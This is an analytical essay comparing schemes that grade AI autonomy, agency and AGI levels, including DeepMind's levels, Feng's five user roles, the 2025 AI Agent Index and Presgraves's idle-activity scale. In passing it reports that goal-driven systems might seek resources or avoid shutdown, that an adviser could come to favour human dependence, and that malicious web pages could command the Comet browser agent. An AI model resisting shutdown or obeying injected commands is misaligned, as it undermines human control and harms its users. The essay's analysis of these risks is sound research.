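Goals have some role in Aguirre's essay. Agency and self-direction both involve pursuing them, and TWiT explains his "autonomy" as the ability to pursue goals independently. A separate spectrum runs from *obedient* systems, which follow their users, to *sovereign* ones, which follow their own goals. But neither Appendix D's test for strong autonomy nor the triggers for the tiers mention goals.

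This is awkward because Aguirre's argument about losing control depends on systems having goals, without which they would have no reason to acquire resources or avoid being shut down. He argues that even a harmless-sounding goal, such as making a lot of money or reducing pollution, will make both useful to the system.

The triad also can't distinguish between systems that differ only in their goals. Suppose two travel assistants are equally intelligent, general and autonomous. One books the trip the customer would like, while the other has learned to maximise an airline's revenue. They are in the same tier, though the customer should trust only the first. The driverless taxis in *Agency in Humans and AI* choose how to reach their destination but not the destination itself. An AI that chose its own ends could have the same levels as these taxis on Aguirre's three properties.

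The omission matters most for passive systems. An adviser that never acts could still be a better strategist than any human and have come to prefer outcomes in which people rely on it more. It would qualify for Aguirre's safe harbour if nobody could easily turn it into an agent. It would be highly intelligent and goal-directed by Bengio and colleagues' list, and it would have some affordances because it can influence the people it talks to. Aguirre sees this danger too. He imagines a chief executive whose AI gives such good advice that the executive ends up just clicking "yes, go ahead", and he thinks it disingenuous to call this "advice" if the adviser is far more powerful than the person it advises.

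There is still a good case for leaving goals out. Many of the harms Aguirre lists, such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power in a few companies, could come from perfectly obedient systems. Those harms depend on whether a system can do a whole job. Goals are also hard to inspect from outside, as Aguirre points out, whereas an auditor can watch whether a system finishes a long task alone. The triad therefore suits a regulator mainly worried about AI replacing people. If the main worry is AI escaping control, Bengio and colleagues' pillars are a better fit.

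Later work gives goals a larger role. Boddy and Joseph grade agency by preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence, the first and last of which concern what a system is trying to achieve. Aguirre's later *Control Inversion* (2025) makes the ability to modify a system's goals one of five requirements for meaningful human control. The others are that people can understand the system, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

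## Google DeepMind's levels of AGI and the autonomy scales that followed

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), defines AGI by how well and how broadly a system performs and grades its autonomy in a separate table, whereas Aguirre later made autonomy part of the definition. ICML, a machine-learning conference, published a version as a position paper in 2024.

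The definition in OpenAI's charter, one of nine earlier definitions of AGI that Morris and colleagues review, best illustrates the case for separating capability from autonomy. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at most economically valuable work. Read literally, this would let a company stop a system from counting as AGI by making it ask permission before every step. Morris and colleagues instead judge a system by its potential, so an AGI would still be an AGI if its developer decided, for legal or safety reasons, not to let it act alone.

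### Performance and generality

*Performance* is how well a system does a task compared with people, and *generality* is the range of tasks it can do to a given standard. Performance has six levels and generality has two, narrow and general. The examples below are Morris and colleagues' ratings from September 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
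| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

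From level 2 up, a system is compared with people who have the relevant skill. One that writes English is compared with adults who are literate and fluent in English, so outperforming half of the world's population would not make it Competent.

A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues expect "most" to mean a very high percentage, but probably not 100%, and they leave the exact figure open. That figure can change a system's level. Suppose a system is Expert at 40% of tasks, Competent at another 35% and Emerging at the rest. It is at least Competent at 75% of tasks, so it is a Competent AGI if "most" means at least 70% and an Emerging AGI if it means at least 90%.

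The language models of 2023 were uneven in this way. Morris and colleagues rated them Competent at short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics. These ratings are now outdated, since later models are far better at mathematics and programming.

Morris and colleagues have also renamed level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional", but the level is the same. The old name is still in use, for example in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of AGI definitions.

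### Six levels of autonomy

Morris and colleagues' second table grades how people and an AI system work together. For each level, it lists a name for the AI's role, examples of risks the level introduces, and the capability that would probably "unlock" it.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Example | Capability likely to unlock it | Example risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The human does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None needed | Those that exist already |
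| 1: AI as a tool | The human controls the task and automates routine parts | Checking grammar | Competent narrow AI | Loss of skills, disruption of established industries |
| 2: AI as a consultant | The AI has a substantial role, but only when a human invokes it | Summarising a set of documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Over-trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
| 3: AI as a collaborator | Human and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Training with a chess program that analyses the games | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI | One-sided emotional attachment, rapid social change |
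| 4: AI as an expert | The AI leads, while the human gives guidance or does subtasks | Advancing scientific discovery | Expert AGI | Mass job losses, widespread ennui, a decline of human exceptionalism |
| 5: AI as an agent | The AI is fully autonomous | A personal assistant that acts alone | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence | Misalignment, concentration of power |

A narrow system usually needs a higher performance level than a general one to unlock the same role. This is because a system that Morris and colleagues rate as Emerging AGI may still be Competent or even Expert at some tasks, and people can give it more autonomy for those.

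Morris and colleagues hold that capabilities unlock new ways of working with AI "but do not determine them". A school may ban AI from an exam however good the AI is, and people learning to drive will still need cars that don't drive themselves, even when self-driving cars can go everywhere. The claim is sensible, but "unlock" suggests that AI can't be given a role until it is capable enough. Morris and colleagues use the word for the point at which a role is likely to be successfully deployed and adopted, and a company can release an unreliable assistant and let it act alone before then.

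The table also lists no narrow system that unlocks level 5, although a driverless taxi is narrow and drives itself. Morris and colleagues say a car with full driving automation would probably be an Exceptional or Superhuman narrow AI, so their table should have a place for it.

Morris and colleagues say their definition of Level 5 implies that the AI acts in an aligned way without continuous oversight and knows when to consult people. Yet they also list misalignment as a risk at that level. An unsupervised assistant that pursues the wrong goal is an example of that risk, but strictly it doesn't meet the definition. It would be simpler to grade how much people supervise the system and to judge separately whether it deserves that freedom.

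Risk depends on both a system's capability and its autonomy. Morris and colleagues expect an Expert AGI to make fewer mistakes than an Emerging one but to displace more workers, so greater capability can reduce one danger while increasing another. This is a good reason to report capability and autonomy side by side.

*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) objects that Morris and colleagues' autonomy levels describe how people choose to deploy a system, not the system's capacity to direct itself. That is accurate, but it is a flaw only if the assessor wants to measure self-direction. Morris and colleagues set out to grade the relationship between people and AI, and someone deciding how closely to supervise a system needs that information.

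### Google DeepMind's ten cognitive faculties

Morris and colleagues did not say which tasks a general system must be able to do. In March 2026, three of them returned to the problem with other researchers at Google DeepMind in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which divides general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

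An assessor would test a system on unpublished tasks for each of ten faculties, give the same tasks to a large sample of people, and report the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty. Burnell and colleagues illustrate the resulting profile only with hypothetical systems, because good tests do not yet exist for several faculties, including attention and learning.

The comparison group has changed since 2023 and is now a demographically representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education, whether or not they are skilled at the task. The 50th percentiles in the two schemes are therefore not equivalent, so a 2026 profile does not convert directly into a 2023 level.

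The ten faculties do not include autonomy. Executive functions include planning, and generation includes controlling a computer, but a system could beat 99% of people at both and still act only when asked. Burnell and colleagues also leave out what they call propensities, such as willingness to take risks, though they consider these important for deployment. Google DeepMind has therefore kept autonomy out of its account of AGI for over two years. This breaks with early use of the term. The 2007 book "Artificial General Intelligence", whose title was suggested by the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, included "autonomous self-control" in its description of AGI.

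### One agent at five levels

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang of the University of Washington, leaves out the AGI levels and grades only autonomy. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without involving the user. The user is whoever made the request, and may be another AI.

They distinguish autonomy from *agency*, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Agency in this sense depends heavily on tools. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it is highly autonomous if it processes figures all day without supervision. An agent with dozens of tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency but less autonomy.

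To show that autonomy can vary independently, they set one agent at five levels of autonomy while keeping its model, tools and the user's request the same. The agent can browse the web, operate other programs, run code and write documents on an ordinary computer it shares with the user. The user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

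At L1 the user is an *operator*. The user plans the research and opens the browser, and the agent suggests search terms. The agent summarises a report when the user clicks a button, and later suggests code while the user turns a dataset into charts. It takes no action that the user hasn't requested or approved.

At L2 the user is a *collaborator*. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The agent reads and summarises reports while the user forms hypotheses and analyses the data. Both add to a shared document. If the agent starts citing papers that don't exist, the user can take over its part of the job.

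At L3 the user is a *consultant*, and the agent leads. A user who wants to postpone the data analysis can't edit the plan, but can ask the agent to change it. The agent asks the user which areas of the literature deserve more attention and checks its references with them. The user can pause the agent and request revisions, but can't necessarily take over.

At L4 the user is an *approver*. The agent shows its plan only to inform the user. It chooses the datasets and interrupts the user when it reaches a login page or needs sign-off. Before writing the report, it proposes a casual document with bullet points and asks for a yes or no, whereas the L3 agent might ask what kind of report the user wants.

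At L5 the user is an *observer*. The agent finds the literature, analyses the data, rewrites the report several times and works around any obstacle. The user can read an activity log and switch the agent off, but can't give it further instructions.

The example shows that developers can change an agent's autonomy without changing its model, but it is less clear that the agent's agency stays the same. The L1 agent has the same software for running code as the L5 agent, but it isn't allowed to use it unless asked. If agency means what an agent can do, restricting when it may use its tools also restricts its agency.

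A level also describes how an agent is designed, which may differ from how people use it. A user who clicks "approve" fifty times without reading has about as much influence as an observer, but the agent would remain at L4. Feng and his co-authors recognise this problem and ask how designers can prevent such rubber-stamping.

They don't think higher levels are better. L1 suits high-stakes expert work, L2 suits someone who wants to learn a skill, and L5 may be justified when the agent works in a closed environment or when human intervention would make the result worse.

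### "Consultant" and "collaborator" change sides

Morris and colleagues name their levels after the AI's role, and Feng and colleagues name theirs after the user's, so the two schemes use "consultant" for nearly opposite arrangements. In Morris and colleagues' level 2, the AI is the consultant and waits for a human to call on it, while in Feng and colleagues' L3, the human is the consultant and the agent decides when to ask.

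"Collaborator" causes less confusion because if the AI is the user's collaborator, the user is also the AI's. But the term is level 3 in one scheme and level 2 in the other, so a company that reports "level 3 autonomy" without naming the scheme could mean either an equal partnership or an agent that leads.

| Feng's level | User's role | Control the agent must provide | Examples from June 2025 | Closest role in Morris and colleagues' scheme |
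|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans, and starts or approves actions | Microsoft Copilot | AI as a tool or consultant |
| L2 | Collaborator | Work can pass either way, and both sides can see progress | OpenAI's Operator | AI as a collaborator |
| L3 | Consultant | The user can give detailed feedback | Gemini Deep Research | AI as an expert |
| L4 | Approver | The agent requests approval for consequential actions | Devin, Manus | AI as an expert or agent |
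| L5 | Observer | An emergency off-switch | The AI Scientist | AI as an agent |

The two scales match only approximately, particularly at the top. Morris and colleagues' fully autonomous AI consults humans when appropriate, which seems closer to Feng's L4, since an L5 agent has no way to consult anyone. Despite its name, OpenAI's Operator is at Feng's L2, where the user is a collaborator, rather than at the level called "operator".

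### Certifying an agent's level

Feng and his co-authors propose *autonomy certificates*, which would state the highest level at which an agent can operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. A developer would submit the agent to an outside body with evidence that it can't operate above the stated level. The body would run its own tests before issuing the certificate, and the developer would have to renew it after changing the agent's tools or environment. Other developers could check the certificate before connecting their own agents to the certified one. They could see, for example, that a group of only L1 agents would get nothing done because every agent would be waiting for instructions.

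In the suggested test, the agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a chosen pass mark, it is at L5. If not, a person or another AI gives it approvals, as at L4, then advice, as at L3, and so on until it passes. The agent's level is the one at which it first passes.

This test partly measures capability, which the definition was supposed to exclude. Suppose an agent completes 75% of tasks alone and 85% with approvals. It is at L5 if the pass mark is 70% and L4 if it is 80%, even though its design is the same. An incompetent agent that never consults its user would get a low level because it fails, even though its users have no way to intervene. A better test for a certificate would record which actions the agent takes without asking, whether or not they succeed.

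### Control of the program and the right to object

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, look inside the software instead of at the user. They work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and they grade how much of a program's course the model decides. Their levels adapt an earlier list from 2024. A program that answers customers' emails could be at any of the five levels:

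| Name | What the model decides | In the email program |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's course | It writes a reply, which the program displays |
| Router | Which of two or more fixed paths to take | It sends complaints one way and orders another |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what inputs | It looks up a particular customer's order |
| Multi-step agent | Whether to continue, and what to do next | It keeps checking records until it can solve the problem |
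| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | It writes and runs a program to correct the records |

A programmer can apply this scale by reading the code, without watching anybody use the system, which is an advantage over Feng's levels. But the scale doesn't account for whether a person approves the model's decisions. A coding assistant that writes three lines to calculate an average, and runs them only after the user clicks "yes", fits the description of the top level. A multi-step agent that moves money through a bank's existing functions is one level lower, even if nobody checks the payments.

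Mitchell and colleagues partly avoid this problem in their text, where full autonomy means writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". The assistant wouldn't qualify if it worked inside a closed test environment. Their argument against full autonomy depends on this narrower meaning, because unconstrained code could override the controls that people rely on.

They also argue that risk increases as users give up control, using accuracy as an example. At the lower levels, a language model's mistake may lead it to choose the wrong tool. In a multi-step agent, each mistake can cause others. With full autonomy, nothing limits how far the result departs from what the user wanted. This is a good reason to be careful, but it treats the model's reliability as fixed. Morris and colleagues' point about Expert AGI applies here, since a more capable model might make fewer errors at a higher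 level than a weak one makes at a lower level.

The OECD's 2022 framework for classifying AI systems has a simpler scale of *action autonomy*, with four levels. For example, a refund program with no action autonomy recommends a refund, and a clerk decides whether to pay it. With low autonomy, the program pays the refund if the clerk agrees. With medium autonomy, it pays unless the clerk objects, and with high autonomy, it pays without involving anybody.

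Feng's levels don't clearly distinguish a system that acts only if a person agrees from one that acts unless a person objects. The difference matters in practice, because if the clerk goes to lunch, the low-autonomy program pays nothing while the medium-autonomy program pays everything. The OECD's scale, however, covers single decisions better than long projects, and it can't distinguish a collaborator who shares the work from a consultant who advises on it.

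### Separate scales for autonomy and agency

Feng et al. distinguish agency from autonomy but give levels only for autonomy. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) define agency as what a system can perceive and affect, and add five levels for it. They write for organisations such as public authorities, where someone must be accountable for each decision.

| Agency level | What the system can do | Example |
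|---|---|---|
| L1 | Reason and write using only what the user supplies | Summarise a document |
| L2 | Use safe local tools | Check a draft form for missing fields |
| L3 | Read outside sources, but not change them | Search a database of court cases |
| L4 | Make outside changes that are cheap to undo | Create a case note that an official can still edit |
| L5 | Make outside changes that are costly to undo | Submit a final filing or make a payment |

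Safin and Balta distinguish the top two levels by how reversible an action is, regardless of who authorises it. A payment, for example, is just as hard to recover if a manager approved it. Their scale also has a natural place for software that acts on live websites, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy matrix does not.

Safin and Balta describe agency and autonomy as separate but coupled. Any combination is possible, but some are unwise. A tool that updates official records only when a person orders each step has high agency and low autonomy. A monitor that scans new laws all day and writes briefings has high autonomy but can only read outside sources. They consider both systems workable. A system that completes and files contracts by itself is high on both scales, and they think technical and legal obstacles still make it the hardest to deploy.

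They count the monitor as read-only because it can't alter an official record. But it is less clearly read-only than they suggest, because it posts briefings on an internal dashboard, and an official may act on a wrong one. Reading can also do harm in other ways. For example, an agent that types a client's name into a public search engine has permanently disclosed it.

Safin and Balta also changed Feng's top autonomy level, L5, without drawing attention to it. In Feng's original, the human observer can only read the log or use the off-switch, but in their version the observer "can intervene", and their example has a supervisor reviewing exceptions. An agent that accepts corrections while it works could therefore be at L5 on their scale but not on Feng's.

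*Separating Capability from Permission*, by researchers at ExxonMobil, pairs five levels of allowed autonomy with a capability scale that runs from C1, a model that returns a result when called, to C5, a system that can run a whole operation. An organisation first assesses capability, which sets the highest autonomy it may allow. It then considers the risk and lowers the autonomy level until the risk is acceptable. If even the lowest level is too risky, the developers have to redesign the system.

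This turns Morris and colleagues' idea of unlocking into a rule, and the rule is too strict for simple systems. A model that only recognises objects is at C1, so the highest level it can have is A1, where it acts only when a person invokes it. But a factory might want such a model to stop a saw as soon as it detects a hand, without waiting for a person to invoke it. The ExxonMobil researchers write that a less capable system may receive more freedom within a tightly limited scope, but their ceiling on allowed autonomy makes no exception for this.

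### The 2025 AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026, is the largest published use of Feng's scale among the works discussed here. Staufer and colleagues selected 30 widely used, general-purpose agents from 95 candidates. Feng is one of the index's authors, so it doesn't independently test whether other people can apply his levels.

The annotators used public information such as manuals, websites and demonstrations. They opened accounts to look at some of the products, but did not test how the agents behaved. Each annotator handled particular categories of information for all the agents, which should help consistency. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but made substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. The results describe the products as of December 31, 2025.

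| Type of agent | Number | Usual autonomy | Individual example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | L1 to L3 | Claude Code, L1 to L4 |
| Browser agents | 5 | L4 to L5 | Perplexity Comet, L4 to L5 |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | L1 to L2 while someone is designing them, often L3 to L5 in use | HubSpot Breeze, L1 to L3 in design and L5 in use |

Many products have a range of levels. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, resembles a simple chatbot when it is only making a plan, but it can take many steps without asking the user when automatic approval is on. A buyer learns little from a range that covers four of the five levels. SAE International avoids this problem with cars by giving each driving feature its own level, and the index could do the same for each mode of a product.

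The business agents have two ranges for a different reason. During design, an AI assistant helps an employee build a workflow by choosing what starts it and what it may do. Once in use, the workflow may run whenever an email arrives or a database changes, with nobody involved. The assistant and the workflow are separate systems, and the workflow is the one that needs supervision.

Staufer and colleagues included only systems with at least intermediate autonomy, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define as doing most tasks alone but needing the principal for critical decisions. Staufer and colleagues equate this with Feng's L2, where user and agent share the work, but it seems closer to L3, where the agent does most of the work and consults the user. If people who know both scales can differ by a level when converting between them, a regulator shouldn't treat the levels as interchangeable.

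Some of the L5 ratings also don't fully fit Feng's definition. An L5 agent must have an emergency off-switch, but Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop HubSpot Breeze or three other agents that run on their own. The agents may have undocumented switches. If they don't, people have even less control over them than the scale's highest level allows for.

At least one other annotator reviewed each entry. They found discrepancies in 37 of 1,350 fields (2.7%) and resolved them by discussion. This rate doesn't show how reliable the autonomy levels are, because only 30 of the fields are autonomy ratings and there is no separate figure for those. Most fields record other things, such as a product's price or the country where its developer is incorporated. The reviewers could have disputed all 30 ratings and the overall rate could still have been 2.7%. Testing the levels' reliability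 would require two people to rate each agent without seeing each other's answers.

Even with these uncertainties, the index is good evidence that companies make agents highly autonomous before AI reaches the matching level of capability. Morris and colleagues expected fully autonomous assistants to succeed only with Exceptional AGI or superintelligence. By the end of 2025, two of the five browser agents, Comet and Browser Use, gave users no way to take part once a task had begun. Security researchers had found that malicious web pages could give Comet commands, and Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation specific to it. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, a summary on the project's website, 13 of the 30 agents had "frontier levels of autonomy", and developers had disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of those.

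## Schemes that add learning, persistence over time and self-started activity

Autonomy scales grade how much an agent involves people while it works on a task, but not whether it learns from the task, remembers it later, or does anything after finishing it. Bent added learning and memory in 2025. *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, which the independent researcher Samuel Presgraves published in July 2026, also grades what a system does when nobody has given it a task.

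### Bent's minimum test

Bent first decides whether a system is an agent at all. It has to meet three requirements:

- Its actions have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment.
- It pursues a goal through plans of several steps and adapts the goal to circumstances.
- It keeps a picture of its environment that lasts between interactions and influences its decisions.

A simple chatbot fails all three. A language model with tools may pass, depending on how developers have connected the tools. Bent accepts that one system can pass while another with a similar design fails.

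A fixed target for optimisation doesn't meet the requirement about goals, so the boat-racing program that circled for points may not be an agent by Bent's test, although Chan and colleagues would call it very goal-directed. The memory requirement is ambiguous, since an "interaction" could be one step of a task or a whole session with a user. If it means a session, a coding assistant that works alone for eight hours but retains nothing for the next session is not an agent.

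Systems that pass the test receive a grade of threshold, intermediate or advanced on each of five dimensions. Bent gives an example for each grade.

| Dimension | Threshold | Intermediate | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental interaction: perceiving, understanding and changing the environment | A robot arm picks up known parts from fixed places | A delivery robot steers around obstacles | A household robot chooses and combines utensils to cook |
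| Learning and adaptation: improving with experience and adjusting to new situations | A document classifier updates in periodic batches | A factory inspection system adjusts to new products as it runs | A traffic system applies what worked in one district to another |
| Autonomy: operating without constant guidance, including when things go wrong | A trading program halts when it detects known problems | An inspection drone chooses among several ways to recover from a fault | A factory controller works out a response to failures it has never met |
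| Goal-directed behaviour: forming, understanding and pursuing objectives | An inventory system reorganises shelves for urgent orders | A project assistant weighs deadlines against the team's workload | A teaching system sets and revises a student's learning objectives |
| Temporal coherence: operating consistently over time through memory and awareness of its state | A smart home remembers recent settings | An assistant remembers preferences across conversations | A research system draws on approaches that failed months ago |

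The three requirements in the minimum test roughly match the bottom of three dimensions: environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour and temporal coherence. The test sets no minimum for learning or autonomy. Bent rates an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner as intermediate on autonomy and temporal coherence because it runs unsupervised and stores a map of the house. But Bent also says it can't improve with experience, which puts it below the threshold grade for learning. Since the vacuum cleaner is still an agent, the learning scale needs a zero grade, which Bent doesn't provide.

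Bent is not consistent about this. Bent excludes old-fashioned expert systems, which apply rules that people wrote in advance, partly because they don't learn, but the vacuum cleaner doesn't learn either. If expert systems have no effect on their environment, they would fail the test anyway, so the appeal to learning is unnecessary.

Each example in the table illustrates one dimension, and some of the example systems would probably fail the minimum test. The example of threshold learning is a document classifier, yet Bent says elsewhere that basic classifiers are not agents. An assessor therefore can't conclude that a system is an agent just because it resembles one of the examples.

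Bent writes "we introduce the term agenticness", although Shavit and colleagues had defined it at OpenAI in December 2023 and Bent cites their paper. Bent chose the word over "agency" because "agency" has a long history in philosophy and sociology and suggests acting intentionally within a moral or social order. Lassiter and Bent cite only Bent when they define agenticness, so their readers could easily think the term is two years newer than it is.

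### Why count learning and memory?

An early argument for counting learning is Russell and Norvig's view that autonomy depends on a system's own experience. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) finds that many later authors relied on this view, and lists the ability to learn among the attributes of agentic AI. Learning also matters in practice, because an agent that learns on the job may later behave differently with customers than it did when the company tested it.

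*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) defines agency as "persistent, goal-directed computation" and points out that persistence makes failures and long-term effects harder to handle, especially when someone has to upgrade or audit a running system.

A system can have learning or memory without the other. The vacuum cleaner remembers the layout of the house but cleans no better for it, while a model that developers retrain on old conversations may improve without remembering any of them. Bent admits that the two are highly interdependent, though, and in one of the worked examples, the same ability counts toward both. A personal assistant is rated intermediate on temporal coherence for remembering its user's preferences and reaches the threshold for learning by updating them.

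Bent's autonomy dimension covers acting without guidance, but its levels differ mainly in how well a system recovers from errors. An unsupervised trading program with only a few preset responses to trouble therefore stays at the threshold. As with OpenAI's independent execution, a system that lacks skill is scored as if it lacked freedom.

### What the metrics measure

Bent called the ratings purely illustrative and left measurement to later work. In September 2026, Lassiter and Bent collected existing metrics and tests, sorted them under the five dimensions, and put them in a public database called the Agent Compendium. The entries under environmental interaction cover navigation and tool use, for example, and those under autonomy include several published scales and measures of safety.

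Many of the metrics measure performance rather than agency. One can tell which a metric measures by asking whether a system with a better score would decide or do more on its own, or would only do the same work better.

Token cost is a clear case of performance. Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, and developers usually pay by the token. Lassiter and Bent include this score, in which a lower number is better:

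cost per success = (tokens generated + tool calls × tokens each call counts for) / tasks completed

An agent that generates 90,000 tokens, makes 30 tool calls counted at 1,000 tokens each, and completes four tasks scores 30,000. If its developers halved that score, the agent would be cheaper to run but no more agentic. Lassiter and Bent list the score under both learning and goal-directed behaviour, but it measures neither. Learning is a change over time, so a single score can't show it. If the same agent's score fell as it repeated a type of task, that would be some evidence of learning. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) takes this approach and proposes tracking a system's rate of self-improvement alongside its other scores.

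Calibration, which they also put under learning, is the match between how confident a system is and how often it succeeds. It doesn't measure how much autonomy a system has, since a program that forecasts rain could be perfectly calibrated without acting on anything. It is still useful for deciding how much autonomy to allow, because a well-calibrated agent can ask for help when it is likely to be wrong.

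Some of the other metrics fit Bent's dimensions better, though not always the ones they are listed under. The *adaptability delta* is a system's score after it has seen a few examples minus its score without any. An agent that rises from 60% to 75% has a delta of 15 points. This is one of the most direct measures of learning in the collection, but Lassiter and Bent list it under goal-directed behaviour. It also understates strong systems, since one that starts at 95% can gain at most five points. The human intervention rate, which they put under autonomy, is the share of tasks where a supervisor has to step in. It is relevant to autonomy, but a low rate could mean that the agent needs no help or that nobody is monitoring it.

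Temporal coherence has the least convincing metrics. One index averages the distance between the internal states a system produces when given the same test input at two different times. An unchanged system would score zero, yet Lassiter and Bent interpret a low score as a sign of instability, which seems backwards. They recommend that researchers develop tests of memory and state awareness, so they evidently consider the existing ones insufficient.

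The compendium also includes an initiative scale from Chiappetta and Mahari's 2026 test of intentionality. At level 0 a system does nothing without a prompt, and at level 4 it sustains activity of its own across contexts. Initiative is only one part of one dimension in Lassiter and Bent's survey, but it is central to Presgraves's scale.

### Scoring systems at work and at rest

Presgraves observes that a system could do extremely well on tests of ability and still become inactive whenever it finished a job. Tests of how long a task an AI can complete alone don't measure this, because somebody has to set the task. The Autonomous Agency Scale therefore gives every system two scores on each dimension, one for when a user has engaged it and one for when it is idle.

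The scheme has seven dimensions but no separate one for learning. *Cognitive autonomy* is thinking without a prompt, and *temporal persistence* is keeping memory and identity across sessions. *Environmental agency* covers noticing the surroundings and using tools. *Social agency* covers starting conversations, modelling people's emotions and enforcing boundaries, while *creative agency* is making and publishing work without being asked. *Self-awareness* means having an accurate model of oneself and does not imply consciousness. *Goal formation* ranges from breaking down a task to setting objectives.

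All seven dimensions use the same six levels.

| Level | Name | General meaning | What counts when the system is idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Dormant | Does nothing without direct input | No activity |
| 1 | Responsive | Reacts to explicit triggers | Holds material for the user to open later |
| 2 | Conditioned | Follows set rules or schedules | Runs a scheduled job, such as a daily digest |
| 3 | Contextual | Adapts to its situation within limits | Responds to an event in a way that suits the context |
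| 4 | Self-directed | Starts action from its internal state | Stays active with every trigger removed |
| 5 | Sovereign | Sets and revises its own goals and operating parameters | Does the same, and is still active with every trigger removed |

To reach level 4, a system has to pass Presgraves's *Idle-Gap Test*. The assessor removes every trigger, including user prompts, scheduled jobs and events in the environment, and checks whether the system still does anything that comes from its own internal state. If it doesn't, it can't score above 3, however well it performs during a task.

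Taken literally, the requirement for self-started activity would exclude all software, because a program runs only when something makes the computer run it. Presgraves therefore distinguishes a clock that dictates what a system does from one that only gives it time to run. A program that posts a quotation every hour follows a rule, so it is at level 2. A program that runs every hour and outputs whatever its current internal state produces can reach level 4, if nobody could predict the content from the timer alone.

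The distinction appears in real systems. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026, *A Life of Its Own*) inspected the code of twelve open-source projects, including four AI companions and four assistants. In both kinds, code such as a timer gives the model an occasion to act, and the model chooses what to do with it. They also interviewed ten people who had built or modified their own companions. These users knew they had set the timer themselves but still felt that the choice was the companion's.

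But a simple setup can produce this kind of activity. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six leading models in a loop that restarted each one as soon as it finished. Each model had a memory and was told that it had no task and could do what it wanted. All 18 runs, of ten cycles each, produced sustained activity. In seven, the model set itself a project. In one of these, OpenAI's o3 began by recalling information about ant colonies, then invented a search algorithm that marked bad routes as well as good ones, wrote a program to test it, and found four bugs by reasoning through the program. In the other eleven runs, the models investigated their own thinking or philosophised about their own nature.

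These were ordinary models that would have sat idle in a normal chat window, so idle activity depends heavily on the loop around a model. It also depends on the instructions. Szeider told the models that all activity had to come from them and that they had to proactively choose what to explore. A strict assessor could say that the models were obeying a very broad request, while a lenient one could count the activity as self-started because the request didn't specify topics such as ants.

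### Busy during tasks, dormant between them

Presgraves scored six systems and averaged their levels across the seven dimensions.

| System | Average when engaged | Average when idle |
|---|---|---|
| Airi, a companion | 3.71 | 3.86 |
| Three task agents: Hermes, Manus and Claude Code | 2.29 to 2.43 | 0.57 to 1.86 |
| Siri | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT | 1.57 | 0.86 |

The three task agents score almost the same when engaged, mainly because they all use tools well and adapt their subgoals as they work. When idle, they run only scheduled tasks. Hermes has the highest idle average of the three because its scheduled tasks include a nightly self-improvement cycle. According to Presgraves, only Airi stays active without triggers. It has a background process that generates thoughts, its moods change over time, and it can message its user or publish creative work unprompted.

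Presgraves built Airi and was the only rater. Airi's scores are based on about eleven months of direct use, up to July 2026, while those for the other five systems are based on documentation and observed product behaviour as of May. Presgraves discloses all this and calls those five scores provisional. The dimensions may also favour companion systems. Social and creative agency, such as starting friendships and publishing poems, make up two sevenths of the average, but an accounting agent needs neither for its work.

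Airi's idle scores depend heavily on two judgements. Presgraves rescored all six systems on July 7, then nine days later raised Airi's idle score for goal formation from 3 to 4 because of features added in June. Without that change, Airi's two averages would be equal, and no system would score higher idle than engaged. Airi's idle scores of 4 also depend on treating its timer as only giving it time to run. Presgraves notes that a rater who rejected this would cap the affected dimensions at 2. If that applied to all six dimensions on which Airi scores 4, its idle average would fall to about 2.1, not far above Hermes.

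The gap between engaged and idle scores for task agents is more believable, because it doesn't depend on how anyone rates Airi and is what one would expect of products designed to finish a task and hand it back. The exact averages mean less, since they treat the levels as equally spaced, which Presgraves acknowledges nobody has established.

### Is a system that starts by itself more of an agent?

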